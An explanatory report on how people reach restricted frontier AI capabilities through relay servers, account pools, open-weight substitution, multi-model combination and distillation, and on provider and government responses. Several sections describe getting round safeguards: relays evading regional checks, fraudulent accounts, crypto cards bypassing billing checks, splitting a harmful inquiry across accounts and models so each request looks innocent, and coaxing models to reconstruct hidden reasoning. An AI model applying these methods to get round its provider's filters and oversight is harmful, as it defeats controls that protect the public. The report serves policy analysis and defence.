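# How restricted AI capabilities are obtained through third parties, and what rules can do about it

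## How access to frontier models is restricted, and where third parties come in

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems available at a given time. The companies that build them exclude some countries, check the identity of some customers, forbid certain uses, and reserve versions with fewer safeguards for organisations they have approved. People outside those limits can still get the same or similar capabilities through third parties, such as a reseller, a business partner with a valid login, or a company that publishes its own model for anyone to download. An intermediary is any party between the company that runs a model and the person who uses its output. Most intermediaries are legitimate businesses, so a developer can't simply shut them all out.

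### From developer to end user

A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough suitable hardware can run the model without asking permission. Some developers publish the weights, which makes the model open-weight. Others sell access to the model while keeping the weights on servers that they or their partners control. A company that runs a model and sells access to it, usually the developer, is called a provider. Its customers type into an app or connect their own software through an API, which lets programs send requests to the model and receive its answers.

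A provider's safeguards include training the model to refuse certain requests, filtering requests and answers, and monitoring for misuse afterwards. The provider can change the filters and monitoring without changing the weights, so it can sell one model with several levels of protection.

There may be several companies between a developer and a user. Anthropic, the US company that develops the Claude models, applies its *Usage Policy* to people who use its apps, businesses that use its API, customers who get access through cloud providers and authorised resellers, and end users of other companies' products that include Claude. For example, a bookkeeper might type a question into an accounting program whose maker buys access to Claude from Amazon's cloud service. Anthropic may never have heard of the bookkeeper, and the software company may have no direct account with Anthropic.

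### Four kinds of restriction

Developers restrict access by location or ownership, identity, purpose and access tier. Anthropic does all four, and its blocking by country is the most rigorous, according to *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (Qian, 2026), so its rules are good examples.

Anthropic excludes countries including China, Russia, North Korea and Iran, as RTÉ, the Irish broadcaster, reported when the company tightened its rules in September 2025. A company can get around a rule based only on country by setting up a subsidiary somewhere else and buying access from there. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) extended the ban to organisations whose ownership puts them under control from an unsupported region, wherever they operate. That includes any entity more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in such a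 region. Because indirect ownership counts, using a holding company in a third country doesn't avoid the ban. The wording would seem to cover a smaller stake that still gave control too.

Anthropic gave two main reasons for the ban. Companies under Chinese control can face legal demands to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, whatever their staff would prefer. They could also use Claude to improve their own models through distillation, which is training one model on the outputs of another. The ban covers both direct customers and those who reach Claude through cloud services, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea*.

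Some restrictions are based on the customer's identity. According to *Identity verification on Claude*, Anthropic requires a government photo ID in some cases and may ask for a live selfie. Banning a particular person is also a restriction by identity.

Restriction by purpose limits what customers may use a model for. The Anthropic policy forbids, among other things, weapons development, disinformation, and finding or exploiting software vulnerabilities without the system owner's authorisation. The same security work is allowed with that authorisation, so a request may not contain enough information to show whether it breaks the rule. Several clauses are aimed at intermediaries. Users may not resell or relay Claude through unauthorised means, give access to people in unsupported regions, or train other AI models on its outputs without permission.

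The clearest current case of restriction by access tier is a pair of products that Anthropic released in November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that they are the same model. Fable is on general sale with strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, while Mythos has fewer restrictions and is available only to organisations that apply and pass a review. Both cost $8 per million input tokens (the word fragments in which providers meter text) and $40 per million output tokens. On one benchmark of scientific work, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* attributes the gap to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened.

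For security work, admission to Mythos runs through Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which has three levels:

- Defense Access is open to individuals and organisations, for work such as incident response and malware analysis.
- Red Team Access is for organisations only and allows up to 75 approved users. It covers exploit development and authorised penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find the weak points.
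- Specialized Access allows up to 25 users, for authorised testing of systems like power grids and interbank transfers. Anthropic reviews these applications together with the US government.

Governments can also restrict a tier, as when a US order in June 2026 interrupted access to the earlier Mythos 5.

### What the provider can observe

A provider can enforce these rules at sign-up, at payment, and when a request arrives, as well as through the contract and by suspending an account. It has different evidence at each point, some of it weak.

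According to its *Privacy Policy*, Anthropic collects a name, an email address and a phone number at sign-up. It also receives from the user's device or browser an IP address (the network address of the connection), a location derived from it, the internet provider, the time zone and various device identifiers. ConductAtlas, a site that analyses companies' legal terms, reproduces the clause in full. These signals are reasonable evidence of where a connection comes from, but not of who owns the company using it. To apply the ownership rule, Anthropic has to rely on what customers declare or investigate their shareholders itself.

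Paying customers also have to provide a card and a billing address. Anthropic tells them to make sure that the address matches the card's country and that the country is on its list of supported locations. This ties the account to a cardholder in a supported country, but it doesn't show whether the cardholder is the person using the model.

Once an account is open, its traffic is the best evidence a provider has, and filters act on it immediately. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes how they worked on the version released in September 2026. Users could ask Fable to find vulnerabilities in software. If they asked it to write an exploit (code that takes advantage of a vulnerability), run a penetration test or scan compiled programs for flaws, the safeguards passed the request to one of the company's Opus models. They did the same with questions about research and development in the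 life sciences. Such filters also catch legitimate work, which is why there is an approved tier. After loosening the cyber rules for Fable 5.1, Anthropic expected about 60% fewer interventions per session in its coding product.

Some misuse shows up only over time or across accounts, so detecting it requires records. Under Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, requests to its Mythos-class models and the answers are kept for 30 days on every platform that offers them, though not always by Anthropic. On Bedrock, a service that sells access to many developers' models, Amazon Web Services (AWS) stores Fable requests and answers for up to 30 days, may have its own staff review them, and does not share them with the developer, according to AWS's *Data retention*. AWS also runs automated checks for abuse, can email customers to ask what they are doing, and can suspend those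 who break the terms or don't reply, according to its *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. If someone split a suspicious project between Bedrock and Anthropic's own API, each company would hold only part of the evidence.

Other arrangements differ in who holds the records of use. On Google's cloud, customers in the Anthropic cyber programme must switch on data sharing with the developer. Some business customers can choose to have nobody retain their data, and Anthropic lets companies with certain products built on Claude offer that option to their own business customers, on agreed terms. A replacement now being introduced, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, keeps the automated monitoring but stores the records in cloud infrastructure that the customer controls. By default, the customer's own staff do any human review. This is sensible for a bank with confidential files, but a company that passes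 access on to others would be reviewing its own traffic, so it matters how carefully Anthropic picks who qualifies.

Contracts cover more of the chain between provider and end user than the technical checks do. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* require both the customer and the customer's users to follow the Usage Policy and the rules on supported regions. Compliance is hard to check because the provider mostly knows only what the customer chooses to report. Anthropic's cyber programme deals with this by limiting what customers may pass on. Approval covers a company's work on its own systems. To serve clients, the company needs a second approval, usually for a "managed service" in which only its own staff use Claude and clients receive only finished work that the staff have reviewed. Products that let customers prompt the model under relaxed safeguards are not yet eligible.

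As a last resort, Anthropic can act against the user's account. If it suspects a violation, it can warn the user, slow or limit the service, or suspend or end access. It also bars banned users from returning through a different account. To enforce that rule, it has to recognise them by the same names, cards, connections and traffic as before.

### Three routes around a restriction

Each of these restrictions applies to one user at one provider. A third party can help that user get around it by publishing a different model, which the rule never covered, or by sharing access through their own account, which the rule covers but the provider may not check. This creates three routes to restricted capabilities.

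One is borrowed access, where the user reaches the same model through someone else's account. The account might be a contractor's lawful login, a foreign subsidiary's subscription, or one that belongs to a relay. A relay is a server that forwards customers' requests to a provider through accounts that are not the customers' own. It usually spreads its traffic over many accounts, known as an account pool.

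Another is substitution, where the user switches to a model without the restriction. The simplest option is an open-weight model run on their own or rented hardware. The user usually gives up some capability or has to wait until an unrestricted model catches up. The substitution lag is the time between a capability appearing in a restricted model and appearing in an unrestricted one.

The remaining route is to combine several models. The user, or software acting for the user, gives the parts of a job that look harmless to a strong model with safeguards, and the parts that model would refuse to a weaker one without safeguards.

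Third-party access weakens restrictions on where a model is used far more than restrictions on what it is used for. Suppose a programmer in an excluded country and a criminal both reach Fable through a relay. The programmer wants help with ordinary code, and the criminal wants a working exploit. The criminal runs into the same filter as every other Fable user, because the filter works on the content of the request and the relay doesn't change that. Nothing in the programmer's request would trigger the filter. Only the checks on location, payment and identity could have kept the programmer out, and the relay's accounts have already passed them. As Qian points out, the provider sees the relay's IP address instead of the user's.

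If the borrowed account has Mythos access, however, the relevant filters are already relaxed, and the main protection left is control over who holds the account. This is probably why Anthropic is so strict about API keys in this programme. A key is a string of characters that lets anyone who has it send requests, so it is very easy to pass on. On Anthropic's own developer platform, Red Team and Specialized customers must already have keys turned off, and from December 15, 2026 Defense Access will not allow them either. If an organisation on one of the two higher levels exceeds its user limit, all its workspaces lose the special access until it is back within the limit.

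Suspension has limited effect on relays. Qian, who relies on informal conversations and desk research, reports that the suppliers behind a banned relay can set up a new one within hours. Suspension works better against a contractor who has leaked a company login, since the contractor can't easily get another.

None of the five enforcement points works against substitution. Someone running a downloaded model has no account with its developer, pays the developer nothing, and can leave out any filter that is separate from the weights. The only remaining controls are the developer's decision to publish the model and perhaps checks by the companies that rent out the hardware. Those hardware checks don't help against relays, because relayed requests run on the provider's own servers.

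Combination is hard to restrict for a different reason, because each request may be acceptable on its own. The user could be a verified customer in a permitted country, asking a well-guarded model for something it should provide. Qian describes a similar case with a single provider, in which someone spreads a harmful inquiry over several stages and accounts so that each request looks innocent. That provider at least has all the requests, though it still has to work out that they belong together. When someone uses several models, some of the requests are held by another company or on the user's own computer.

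## Resold access through relay servers

The best-studied relays sell people in China access to US models and are known there as transfer stations. Qian lists professors, students, engineers and hobbyists among the customers. Some AI labs also buy from relays to collect training data, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*.

### One request, there and back

Suppose a programmer in Shanghai wants Claude to fix a bug. She has already opened an account with a relay, paid in yuan through WeChat or Alipay, and received a key that the relay issued itself. Her coding software sends the question and the relevant files to the relay's server, which is outside China. The server picks one of the accounts in its pool and forwards the request to Anthropic with that account's credentials. Anthropic runs the model and returns the answer to the relay, which passes it on to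 her. According to *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud* (Lenhard, 2026), the relay then multiplies her usage by a multiplier that sets the price and deducts the result from her balance.

The programmer sees an answer labeled with a model's name but has no direct way to check which model wrote it. The relay's operator can read everything, including her question, her files, the answer and the record of her payment. Anthropic also receives her question and files, plus whatever name, card and phone number someone used to open the account, but of these only her files could reveal who she is.

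Relays can also distort a provider's statistics. Singapore led the world in Claude use per person in April 2026, and Qian hints that Chinese users may be part of the reason. The ranking is weak evidence of this, since Singapore is also a rich city with many technology companies.

According to Lenhard, pools include accounts with consumer apps built on a model as well as accounts with model providers, and relays can send traffic through a company's customer-support chatbot if it lacks strict limits. The provider then sees only a normal business customer whose usage has gone up, and that business pays the bill. Willison (2026), an independent software developer, worries that a market can now profit from finding each new unprotected app. He wants providers to let customers set a strict spending cap on every API key.

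### How relays differ from lawful aggregators

An aggregator is a company that gives software developers access to many providers' models through one account. Its servers receive requests, forward them and return the answers, so it looks just like a relay on a network diagram. But lawful aggregators charge standard rates under open contracts with the providers, as Qian explains, while relays exist to get around the providers' rules.

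Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, needed a more exact test, because they were about to audit such services. They use the term "shadow API" for a service that meets four conditions:

- It offers indirect access to frontier models whose weights are not public.
- It gets around the official provider's regional limits.
- It sells access through its own credentials or credits, not the customer's.
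- It does not publicly document its route to the provider.

This definition excludes the big cloud platforms, aggregators that disclose their routing, and private gateways that people run with their own credentials. Zhang and colleagues found 17 services that fit it. Individuals who did not clearly disclose their identity ran 15 of them, and only one had a valid company registration in China.

A provider can't tell the two kinds of business apart by their software either. Companies use the same open-source gateway programs to put their own accounts behind one address, with quotas for each team. In Lenhard's view, the use becomes illegitimate when an operator fills the gateway with stolen, leaked or pooled keys and resells the access against the providers' terms. So a provider that spots a gateway still has to find out whose accounts are behind it and who is paying. Price is probably a better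 clue, because a business that pays the provider for everything it resells can't offer huge discounts for long.

### The supply chain

Qian's study, published in May 2026, describes a chain in which most participants never deal with each other directly. The suppliers at the top include account merchants, who register accounts in bulk or buy existing ones. Other suppliers provide foreign phone numbers for the sign-up check, payment cards that work abroad, and network connections that appear to come from a permitted country. More technical suppliers study Anthropic's software to learn when its detection methods have changed.

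The relay operator sits between the pool of accounts and the paying customers. The visible part of the job is running the server and taking payments. The operator also spreads traffic across the pool, retires accounts before Anthropic flags them, and adapts when Anthropic's abuse detection changes. Lenhard treats the account pool as a separate business that sells to relays, but adds that many operators run both.

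The relay's customers include individual programmers, companies that use it for internal work, and makers of apps with a built-in model. Secondary resellers buy access wholesale and repackage it for individual customers on shopping sites. The person who types a question may therefore be three or four companies away from the account used to send it to the model.

Reporting from Beijing suggests that resellers operate openly. The Information's *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* describes an office building in Haidian, a district full of universities and technology companies, where one occupant said that six of the roughly 30 tenants sold Chinese customers access to US models. According to a summary by a Korean columnist, 안 (2026), in *[안광섭 AI 진테제] 중국의 토큰 그레이마켓...미국AI 정가 10%에 판매*, the article puts the number of resellers nationwide between thousands and tens of thousands.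 So wide a range is little more than a guess, and a count from one building doesn't narrow it.

IANS's *Underground market for Anthropic’s Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage* (2026) also reports that some resellers use shell companies instead of fake individuals. They set up these companies in Southeast Asia, the Middle East or the United States, and the companies sign business contracts with Anthropic or AWS. IANS, an Indian news agency, relied on a Korean newspaper's account of the original reporting, so its version is two steps removed from the source. If it's right, these resellers exploit the ownership rule's reliance on what customers declare.

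### Why closing one link doesn't stop the trade

Almost nobody runs the whole supply chain, so no single closure shuts it all down. If Anthropic bans one account, the relay switches to another in its pool. If Anthropic bans every account a relay holds, suppliers can provide new ones, and some businesses reportedly specialise in replacing banned accounts within 24 hours. If the relay's operator gives up, customers can move to a competitor and suppliers can sell to other relays.

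The suppliers that resellers use don't depend on AI for their business. Someone who sells phone numbers for Claude accounts can also sell them for spam or loan fraud, and Qian argues that these trades reinforce each other. According to IANS, some resellers registered Claude accounts with email addresses left over from earlier cryptocurrency ventures. The suppliers would stay in business even if a provider made its accounts worthless to resellers.

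Providers have tried banning accounts on a large scale. Just Security, an online journal of law and security policy, reports that when Anthropic banned the accounts behind three distillation campaigns, others replaced them within hours. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with unrelated traffic. *AI Service Proxies*, an entry in a catalogue of attack techniques kept by the US research organisation MITRE, adds that proxy services also spread their traffic over several cloud platforms.

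Payment checks are also harder to enforce than they look. Anthropic's check on the billing address can be bypassed with crypto cards, which are payment cards funded from a cryptocurrency wallet, often with stablecoins (digital tokens pegged to an ordinary currency such as the dollar). Many carry the Visa or Mastercard logo, so a merchant can't easily tell who holds them or where. *The Interplay Between AI, Crypto, and Illicit Transactions Revealed* (China Money Network, 2026) reports that *The Economist* found card companies that asked for no identity information or didn't check it properly. Some advertised this. Others cap payments to certain vendors, so card issuers can limit these purchases when they want to.

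*How Chinese AI Proxy Services Gain Access to U.S. Models* (Chainalysis, 2026) reports that 40 of 100 relay services surveyed accepted cryptocurrency, mostly stablecoins. Many of these payments go through escrow services or outside processors that separate buyer from seller, according to *中國AI黑市繞道串接美頂級模型 四成交易用加密幣洗錢付款* (方, 2026). That article's headline wrongly applies the 40% figure to transactions. Chainalysis counted services that accept cryptocurrency, and most customers may still pay through WeChat or Alipay.

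Chainalysis also found that payments from wallets it suspects are linked to China rise in the days after a US company releases a new model. Customers may be rushing to try the model, but Chainalysis acknowledges that it can't confirm the cause from its data. It sells tools for tracing cryptocurrency, so it has a commercial interest in showing that crypto matters in this trade. It also describes the exclusion of Chinese users as a US government ban, but Anthropic's sales ban is its own policy.

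### How many relays there are

The security firm Team Cymru made the largest count so far, in September 2026. *80,000 relay servers help users in China* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the firm confirmed 10,867 relays in eight days of scanning data and that the total later grew to more than 80,000. The first 10,867 were spread across 457 hosting networks, and no hosting company had more than about 11% of them, so removing every relay at the largest host would have left nearly nine in ten running.

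Nearly all of the 10,867 servers ran one of two related programs by the same developer. The code is public, and other people have made more than 8,000 copies of the newer program's repository, so removing the original would at most slow down updates.

The dominance of those two programs also suggests the count is incomplete. Zhang and colleagues found that 11 of their 17 services used a different family of gateway software, and Lenhard found the same family behind almost every relay he looked at. If Team Cymru's scan worked by recognising particular programs, it would have missed most relays running software from that family.

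The count may be too high as a measure of resale, because a server that runs relay software isn't necessarily a business. A company may use one for its own staff, and Qian mentions Chinese developers who built private relays to keep their data away from commercial ones. Cimpanu (2026) reports in *Network of 10,000 AI servers masks Chinese malicious activity* that Team Cymru looked more closely at 100 of the servers it had found, and that they were passing traffic, mostly from China, to Western AI services. Some groups of servers were being used to get around regional bans, and others seemed to be collecting outputs for distillation. One operator can run many servers, so neither 10,867 nor 80,000 is a count of sellers or customers.

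Team Cymru also measured traffic in one US-hosted cluster. Over eight days in late August, more than 4,000 addresses in China and Hong Kong connected to 304 relays, uploading about 14 terabytes and downloading more than 7. An address can represent one person, a whole office or another reseller, so the number of users could be much higher or lower than 4,000.

Seventeen relays sent traffic straight to Anthropic's API, uploading about 81 gigabytes and downloading about 1.4, a ratio of 58 to 1. The researchers thought the volume could fit large-scale automated querying, but they couldn't read the requests or the answers, so they couldn't tell whether anyone was distilling Claude. I expect ordinary programming also uploads far more than it downloads, because coding software tends to send long files and the earlier conversation with each new question and get back a few lines of code.

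### The price, and how relays can afford it

Qian found that relays usually charge 1 RMB for usage officially priced at $1. At an exchange rate of 7 RMB to the dollar, that is about 14 cents, a discount of about 86%. A million output tokens from Claude Fable 5.2, which list for $40, would cost about $5.70. Qian also gives a figure of 10% of the official price, or about 0.7 RMB per dollar of usage, which is the low end of the market.

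Lenhard found even lower prices in June. The ten cheapest of the 49 relays he tracks had median discounts between 94.1% and 97.8%. One package offered $3,333 of Anthropic usage for 425 RMB, or about 0.13 RMB (less than 2 cents) per dollar of usage. Lenhard works for Vectoral, which sells fraud detection. Much of his account comes from a Chinese forum where relay operators discuss their methods.

There are several ways for a relay to charge so little, and the evidence for them varies a lot.

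| Source of margin | How it works | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Free credits | Suppliers open accounts in bulk to collect the $5 of usage that Anthropic gives new customers | Good. Lenhard dealt with this kind of abuse as an engineer, and Qian and Team Cymru also report it |
| Shared subscriptions | Several customers share a $200-a-month plan, which costs far less than the same usage through the API | Good. Team Cymru found that the main relay program can turn subscriptions into API access |
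| Unused quota and special discounts | Relays resell what other account holders don't use, or access bought at company or university rates | Limited. Qian relies on public discussions |
| Stolen payment details | Suppliers pay with stolen cards, or use the service and then reverse the charge | Reported by Qian and Lenhard, but nobody knows its share of the market |
| Model swapping | The relay sends the request to a cheaper model and labels the answer as the expensive one | Strong signs at some services, from tests by Zhang and colleagues |
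| Inflated usage | The customer pays for more tokens than the job needed | Partly a side effect of changing accounts; deliberate padding is only suspected |
| Sale of logs | The operator sells customers' requests and answers as training data | Anthropic alleges one case; how common it is remains unknown |

Free credits bring in little per account. If an operator charges 1 RMB per dollar of usage at list prices, $5 of credit sells for about 70 cents, so the email address, phone number and card used to open the account must together cost less than that for the operator to profit. At the same rate, the operator must sell $1,400 of usage a month to break even on a $200 monthly subscription.

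Inflated usage makes the real discount smaller than the advertised one. Providers charge much less for text that a model has recently processed on the same account, and a relay that keeps changing accounts loses this saving. If a job uses twice as many full-price tokens as it would on an official account, an 86% discount shrinks to 71%.

The most disputed claim is that relays sell their logs. Several Chinese developers described relays that use cheap access to attract customers and make their real profit from selling the records, and Qian thinks the lowest prices depend on these sales. Low prices don't prove this, however, because an account opened with a stolen card costs the operator almost nothing. In May, Qian found no confirmation that relays were selling logs systematically, although collections of Claude's outputs of unclear origin were circulating online.

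In September, according to 안, Anthropic made the more specific claim that SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, had bought records of relay users' Claude conversations from a data vendor. 안 discloses that he is a business partner of MiniMax, which Anthropic also accused in the same report.

### Whether buyers get the model they pay for

Zhang and colleagues, most of them at the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Germany, searched the published code of papers from two major AI conferences for addresses of unofficial services. They then searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for other projects that used the same addresses. They identified 17 services, which appeared in 187 research papers, 116 of them accepted by peer-reviewed conferences or journals.

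The researchers tested three of the 17 services in depth, chosen for popularity, accessibility and range of models. Qian's article mistakenly says they audited all 17. They tried eight models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek on each of the three services, making 24 combinations, and compared the results with those from the official APIs. They ran every experiment three times and averaged the scores.

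One of the biggest gaps was on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82% correctly through the official API and about 37% through the relays. On tests of harmful answers, some relay scores were lower than the official model's and others were nearly twice as high. A safety researcher who used one of these services could publish a result about the wrong model.

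A low score shows that the customer isn't getting the official model's performance, but it doesn't show why. The relay might have swapped the model or might just be unreliable. To look for swaps, the researchers used fingerprinting, which sends a model carefully chosen questions and compares its answers with those of known models. Eleven of the 24 combinations failed to match the advertised model, and three more differed from it substantially.

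Fingerprinting is probabilistic, so even a close match with a different model suggests a swap but doesn't prove it. Zhang and colleagues make no claims about the operators' intentions or about the 14 services they didn't test. A relay that passed could also have changed its models afterward. The audit included no Claude models, so it provides no direct evidence about the Claude relays that Qian describes. Operators of those relays probably have more reason to swap, since replacing an expensive model saves more money.

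Some buyers pay to get around a restriction and receive a model they could have used anyway, so counts of relays or their traffic overstate how much restricted capability gets through. This substitution keeps restricted models from some buyers more effectively than others. A well-funded lab can compare a relay's answers with those from an official account and drop a supplier that cheats, while a student with one difficult question may never notice.

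### Who gets hurt, and the law in China

A relay's operator receives everything its customers send, which for programmers often includes their employer's code. According to Qian, Chinese developers warn one another that operators could use logs of this data for fraud or blackmail. Customers also have little protection if a service disappears with their balance. Four of the 17 services that Zhang and colleagues identified had closed by the time they finished writing.

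Relays also harm people who never use them. Qian heard in informal conversations that agents travel to lower-income countries in Africa and Latin America to recruit people who will pass an identity check in person. A documented precedent is the black market around Worldcoin, a project that scans people's eyes to confirm that they are unique humans. Traders collected scans from people in Cambodia and Kenya and sold them for less than $30 each. Someone who buys a face and an ID for a Claude account can reuse them to open a fraudulent bank account, and the person they belong to may be held responsible.

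Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) describes underground markets for stolen access to models. It also describes businesses left with fraudulent cloud charges of hundreds of thousands of dollars after their credentials were stolen. It isn't clear how much of the stolen access is resold through Chinese relays.

Most relays also break Chinese law, which requires AI services to register with the authorities and pass a security assessment. Most do neither. Qian writes that small operators generally go unpunished and that the Chinese government isn't very motivated to stop developers from using US models. When China's internet regulator opened an inquiry in September 2026, it questioned the AI companies that Anthropic had accused, according to 안's summary of The Information's reporting. The risk for a relay rises as it grows, so operators have a good reason to stay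 small, and many small relays are harder for a provider to shut down.

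## Copying a model's abilities through resold access

Most people who buy access through a relay want to use the model's answers directly, but an AI company may want to train its own model on them so that it learns to do what the restricted model does. This is called distillation, and banning accounts works much less well against it. If Anthropic bans the account behind a relay, a programmer who uses it loses Claude until the relay switches to another account, but a company that has already trained on Claude's answers keeps what its model has learned.

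### How distillation works

The developer of a weaker model sends a large number of prompts to a stronger one, stores the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. By choosing the prompts, it chooses which skills to copy. It never touches the stronger model's weights, so the security that US companies have built around those weights doesn't help. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes four things a developer can get from the stronger model:

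- New training data, such as invented tasks with worked solutions.
- Chains of thought, which are the step-by-step reasoning a model writes before its answer. Many US developers hide these, so distillers try to trick the model into revealing them.
- Data cleaning, where the stronger model removes errors and junk from a training set.
- Grading, where the stronger model scores the weaker one's attempts and training rewards the better ones.

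Much distillation is lawful and routine. AI companies distill their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, as Black Forest Labs did with its image generator. OpenAI sells distillation tools to business customers, and the Allen Institute for AI, a US research organisation, used distillation techniques to build its open-weight model Olmo 3. The objection is to distilling a model without permission. CNAS reserves the term "adversarial distillation" for large-scale copying through unauthorised access, on behalf of a foreign adversary or a company under its jurisdiction. A French company that copied Claude this way would also break Anthropic's terms, but its copying wouldn't fit that definition.

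A copied model may lack the original's safeguards. The copy doesn't include the provider's filters, and it would learn to refuse requests only if its training included refusals. Someone collecting answers about code has little reason to include them. Anthropic thinks illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards.

The filters stop a distiller from collecting thousands of exploits simply by asking Fable for them. The distiller can still copy its general skill at reading and writing code, which is also useful for attacks. Piyush Sharma, who runs an AI security company, argues in Johnson (2026), *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable*, that copying a model that can reason about software weaknesses also copies that ability. He gave no measurements, and how much of the ability can be copied despite the filters is an open question.

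### Anthropic's February 2026 disclosure

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

| Company | Exchanges | What it wanted | What linked the traffic to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, and politically safe answers to sensitive questions | Request metadata that Anthropic traced to specific researchers |
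| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, tool use and computer vision | Metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use | Metadata, infrastructure, and timing that fit its public product plans |

MiniMax accounts for nearly four-fifths of the exchanges, and DeepSeek, the best known of the three companies, for less than 1%. The accounts averaged about 690 exchanges each, which one busy programmer could reach. Moonshot used only hundreds of accounts, so they must have been far busier than average.

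A distiller can get around hidden reasoning by asking the model to reconstruct it. DeepSeek gave Claude a finished answer and asked it to imagine the reasoning behind it and write it out step by step. The result may not match how Claude would have reached the answer, but it is still usable training data. A distiller can also drop the original model's restrictions and use that model to help build different ones. DeepSeek had Claude write harmless alternatives to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to teach its own models to steer away from such topics.

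Anthropic caught the MiniMax campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

Most of the individual requests were unremarkable. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning fully, which any business customer might write. The campaigns were recognizable because hundreds of coordinated accounts sent tens of thousands of variations on one prompt. Anthropic said it had high confidence in linking the campaigns to companies, based on IP addresses, request metadata, infrastructure and, in some cases, evidence from other firms that had seen the same actors on their own platforms.

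Metadata that leads to a named employee would be strong evidence. But Anthropic published its conclusions without the records behind them, and it didn't explain how such identifying details got through the relays. Anthropic also has a stake in the argument, because it supports export controls on advanced chips and used the disclosure to argue that the rapid progress of Chinese labs doesn't show that those controls have failed.

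Other US companies reported similar activity in the same month. According to Defense One (2026), OpenAI told a congressional committee that it had seen signs that DeepSeek was still trying to distill US models, using new methods to hide its attempts. Google described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at extracting its model's reasoning, but didn't name a culprit.

After the February campaigns, Anthropic tightened its checks on accounts for education, security research and startups, which fraudsters had exploited most. In a letter dated June 10, it accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of generating more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between April 22 and June 5, according to *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, a Reuters story carried by Euronext. That is about 640,000 exchanges a day, and the total exceeds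 that of the three earlier companies combined. Better detection might explain some of the increase, but the new checks hadn't stopped such campaigns.

### The US government's accusations

In a memo on April 23, 2026, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote that foreign entities, mainly in China, were running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distill US frontier models. He named no companies, but a State Department cable soon named the three that Anthropic had accused, as TechRadar's *'Extraction and distillation'* reported.

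In the memo, Kratsios said he planned to share information with US companies, help them coordinate, and develop best practices with them, according to Security Management, a trade magazine. Lawfare, a US publication on law and national security, doubted that these steps would worry Chinese labs. The Chinese embassy called the White House's accusation "pure slander", according to a PC Gamer headline.

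On July 22, Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Fable 5 to develop its Kimi K3 model. He said the company used an internal platform to switch quickly between ways of reaching US models. He didn't say how the government knew this, and Moonshot didn't answer Johnson's request for comment.

A much more detailed accusation followed on September 8, when the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published advisory AA26-251A, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. They say the requests went through the developers' own APIs, cloud platforms, aggregators, relays, and premium subscriptions bought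 in bulk and shared among teams, and switched automatically to another path if a provider blocked one.

The agencies' list of the US models that each company targeted is less reliable than it looks. They write that DeepSeek distilled 12 models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But the 12 include OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. R1 came out in January 2025, before most of the listed models existed, so DeepSeek could have used those models for later versions but not for the original R1. The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model that anyone can download, so Moonshot had no access restriction to get around in that case.

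These mistakes suggest that the lists were compiled carelessly, but they don't show that the accusations are false. The entries for DeepSeek and Moonshot also don't explain how the agencies connected the traffic to the companies. The agencies are more cautious about Beijing's role, writing that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness". SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the agencies present no direct evidence of state direction.

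Liu Chang, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy, dismissed the advisory as a deliberate attack on China's AI development, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. None of the six companies responded to requests for comment. Critics also point out that US developers face lawsuits for training on other people's work without permission, as CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* mentions. This criticism is more relevant to who deserves sympathy than to whether the campaigns happened.

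### What the agencies want providers to do

The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend three measures. Providers should look for suspicious patterns, such as a new account that immediately uses its full allowance or a subscription that carries the traffic of a whole company. They should compare their findings with those of cloud platforms and aggregators. They should also subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers so that the answers are less useful for training.

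According to SecureWorld, an altered answer might contain shallower reasoning or reach the right result by a different path. The provider wouldn't tell the account holder, since a distiller who knew would move to another account, but it should tell safety researchers about any changes. Distillers are hard to tell apart from legitimate users, because a company running a large benchmark also sends many similar requests. The Next Web objects that a customer flagged by mistake would get worse answers and have no way to find out.

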